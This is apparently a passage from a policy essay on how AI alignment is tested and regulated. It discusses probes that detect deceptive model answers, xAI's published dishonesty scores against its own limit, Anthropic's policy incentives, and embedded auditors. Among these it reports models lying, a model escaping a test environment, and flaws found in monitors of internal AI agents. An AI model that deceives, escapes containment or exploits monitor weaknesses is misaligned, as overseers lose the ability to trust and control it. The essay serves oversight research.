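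Precedents for this reply are mixed. New York City specified a formula for bias and auditors began to calculate it, but the formula already existed in federal guidelines. In Khan's example, Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents counted. A mandate is more likely to improve tests that already roughly work, such as those for lying, than to produce one for hidden aims. It could also preserve a poor test, because agencies must consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule.

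Seth and Sankarapu would supplement behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it produces an answer. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This would be very useful where deception is common, but if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe would flag about ten honest responses for every deceptive one.

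Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier repeats the developer's probe and two related tests on secure hardware. The verifier would set the pass marks beforehand and publish the outcome even if the tests failed. They think the simpler parts are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, while the rest remains out of reach for the largest models, which matter most to regulators. If the method turns out not to work, they would prefer that governments reduce what they ask developers to prove rather than accept weak evidence for the same claims.

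### How consequences affect the results

A test will change little unless a bad result matters to someone. But a developer that expects a heavy penalty for a bad result has a reason to avoid one, and it controls many of the judgements the result depends on. xAI and Anthropic both set thresholds for themselves, but the effects were very different.

xAI's August 2025 framework set a limit of 50% on lying in MASK. The company's model cards, with Microsoft's page for Grok 4 Fast, give these scores:

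| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) |

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) confirms the 71.9%, and the reasoning around it is odd. xAI explains that it ran most of the Grok 4 tests again because people could use the coding model for general chat. It then plays down the result on the grounds that it doesn't expect many people to do so. The critical blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* observes that the company never directly acknowledged breaking its own limit.

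The Grok 4.1 card confirms the 49% figure, which is the rate of lying, although Gallagher calls it an honesty rate. On another 1,000 questions of the same kind, Grok 4.1 could easily have scored anything from 46% to 52%, so the result is too close to the limit for anyone to be confident that the model's true rate is below it. A law that sets a threshold would need to require a margin for chance.

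xAI may have chosen a limit that its main model met comfortably, since Grok 4 had already scored 43% when the limit came in. Later models would then have scored 47% and 49% because they happened to be somewhat less honest. This is a simpler explanation than xAI training its models until they just passed. The 27% is also hard to interpret, because the Grok 4.20 card reports the same 43% for Grok 4 as the Grok 4.1 card, despite using a modified test. Either the changes made no difference to Grok 4's score, or xAI compared scores from two different tests.

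The limit apparently did not deter xAI from testing or publishing, because the company could break it without consequences. Testing did not depend on the limit either, since xAI removed it in June 2026 and still reported results on a version of MASK in August.

Anthropic took its thresholds more seriously, and they seem to have caused more trouble. Karnofsky explains that under the company's old policy, a model that reached certain levels of ability in weapons or AI research would need protection even against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach these levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without something close to a pause in development. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company.

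In the original post, Karnofsky describes pressure on staff both to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and "to declare our risk mitigations to be on track to be strong enough". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for changing the policy. Karnofsky led the change and works for Anthropic, so he had reason to dwell on the old policy's faults. But his account is more credible because it also invites doubts about the company's earlier risk assessments.

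Karnofsky thinks some binding targets work, even though others backfire. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many departments, and he thinks the company wouldn't have managed it without something like the policy. He thinks this target worked because it was ambitious but achievable. If a model did badly on an alignment evaluation, an achievable requirement might be to monitor it more closely, release it to fewer customers, or fix the problem and test again.

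The new policy instead requires risk reports that describe the level of risk, with no set penalty for a bad finding. Karnofsky expects these reports to be easier to write honestly. That is plausible for a company that has already decided to test, but the lack of a set penalty does not make a company test if it would rather not know the results.

A law can give a developer a reason to test by making a missing result cost more than a bad one. Suppose a developer thinks a test has a 20% chance of a bad result, which would cost it $50 million in delays. Testing then has an expected cost of $10 million, plus the cost of the test. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, would not persuade the developer to test, but a ban on releasing untested models probably would.

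### Outside evaluators

A developer that has to run alignment evaluations can still lean towards a favourable reading of the results, which is the main argument for having outsiders run them. Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a model over the internet before its release. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

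In a pilot in March 2026, one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In a second pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

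Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessments, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

Charnock and colleagues want each company to agree in advance with its evaluators on terms for access, security, independence and legal protection. Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work can see, and a company that refused a request would give its reasons. The assessments would run continuously so evaluators could check whether a fix had worked.

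The March pilot is good evidence for inside access because it found weaknesses Anthropic had missed. But it tested monitoring systems, and an evaluator can see when a monitor misses a harmful action. Alignment is harder to assess because a company's records and staff interviews may not reveal whether a model has a hidden aim. Inside access might still help, since the probes Seth and Sankarapu describe rely on a model's internal activity, which independent verifiers usually cannot see.

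Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for the largest companies, since even six evaluators at each of about five leading developers would be only 30 people. Finding them may be harder. Khan thinks there are barely any qualified auditors, and a government agency would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. Charnock and colleagues also expect assessments to take up company staff's time, and accept that evaluators may come across trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing.

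Independence is harder, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a developer or auditing one they had worked for. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, though their rules would also restrict them. Khan suggests that with so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself. It would have no client to please, but it would probably have to recruit from the companies it assessed.

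Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. They put the best current practice at the first level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

The right to publish matters as much as access, because a company could otherwise withhold an unfavourable assessment as easily as one of its own tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so either company could presumably narrow or end its arrangement after an unfavourable report. A statute could make access a condition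 of release. It could also require evaluators to send the regulator an unredacted copy, so that the regulator could check whether the redactions protected trade secrets or hid bad results.
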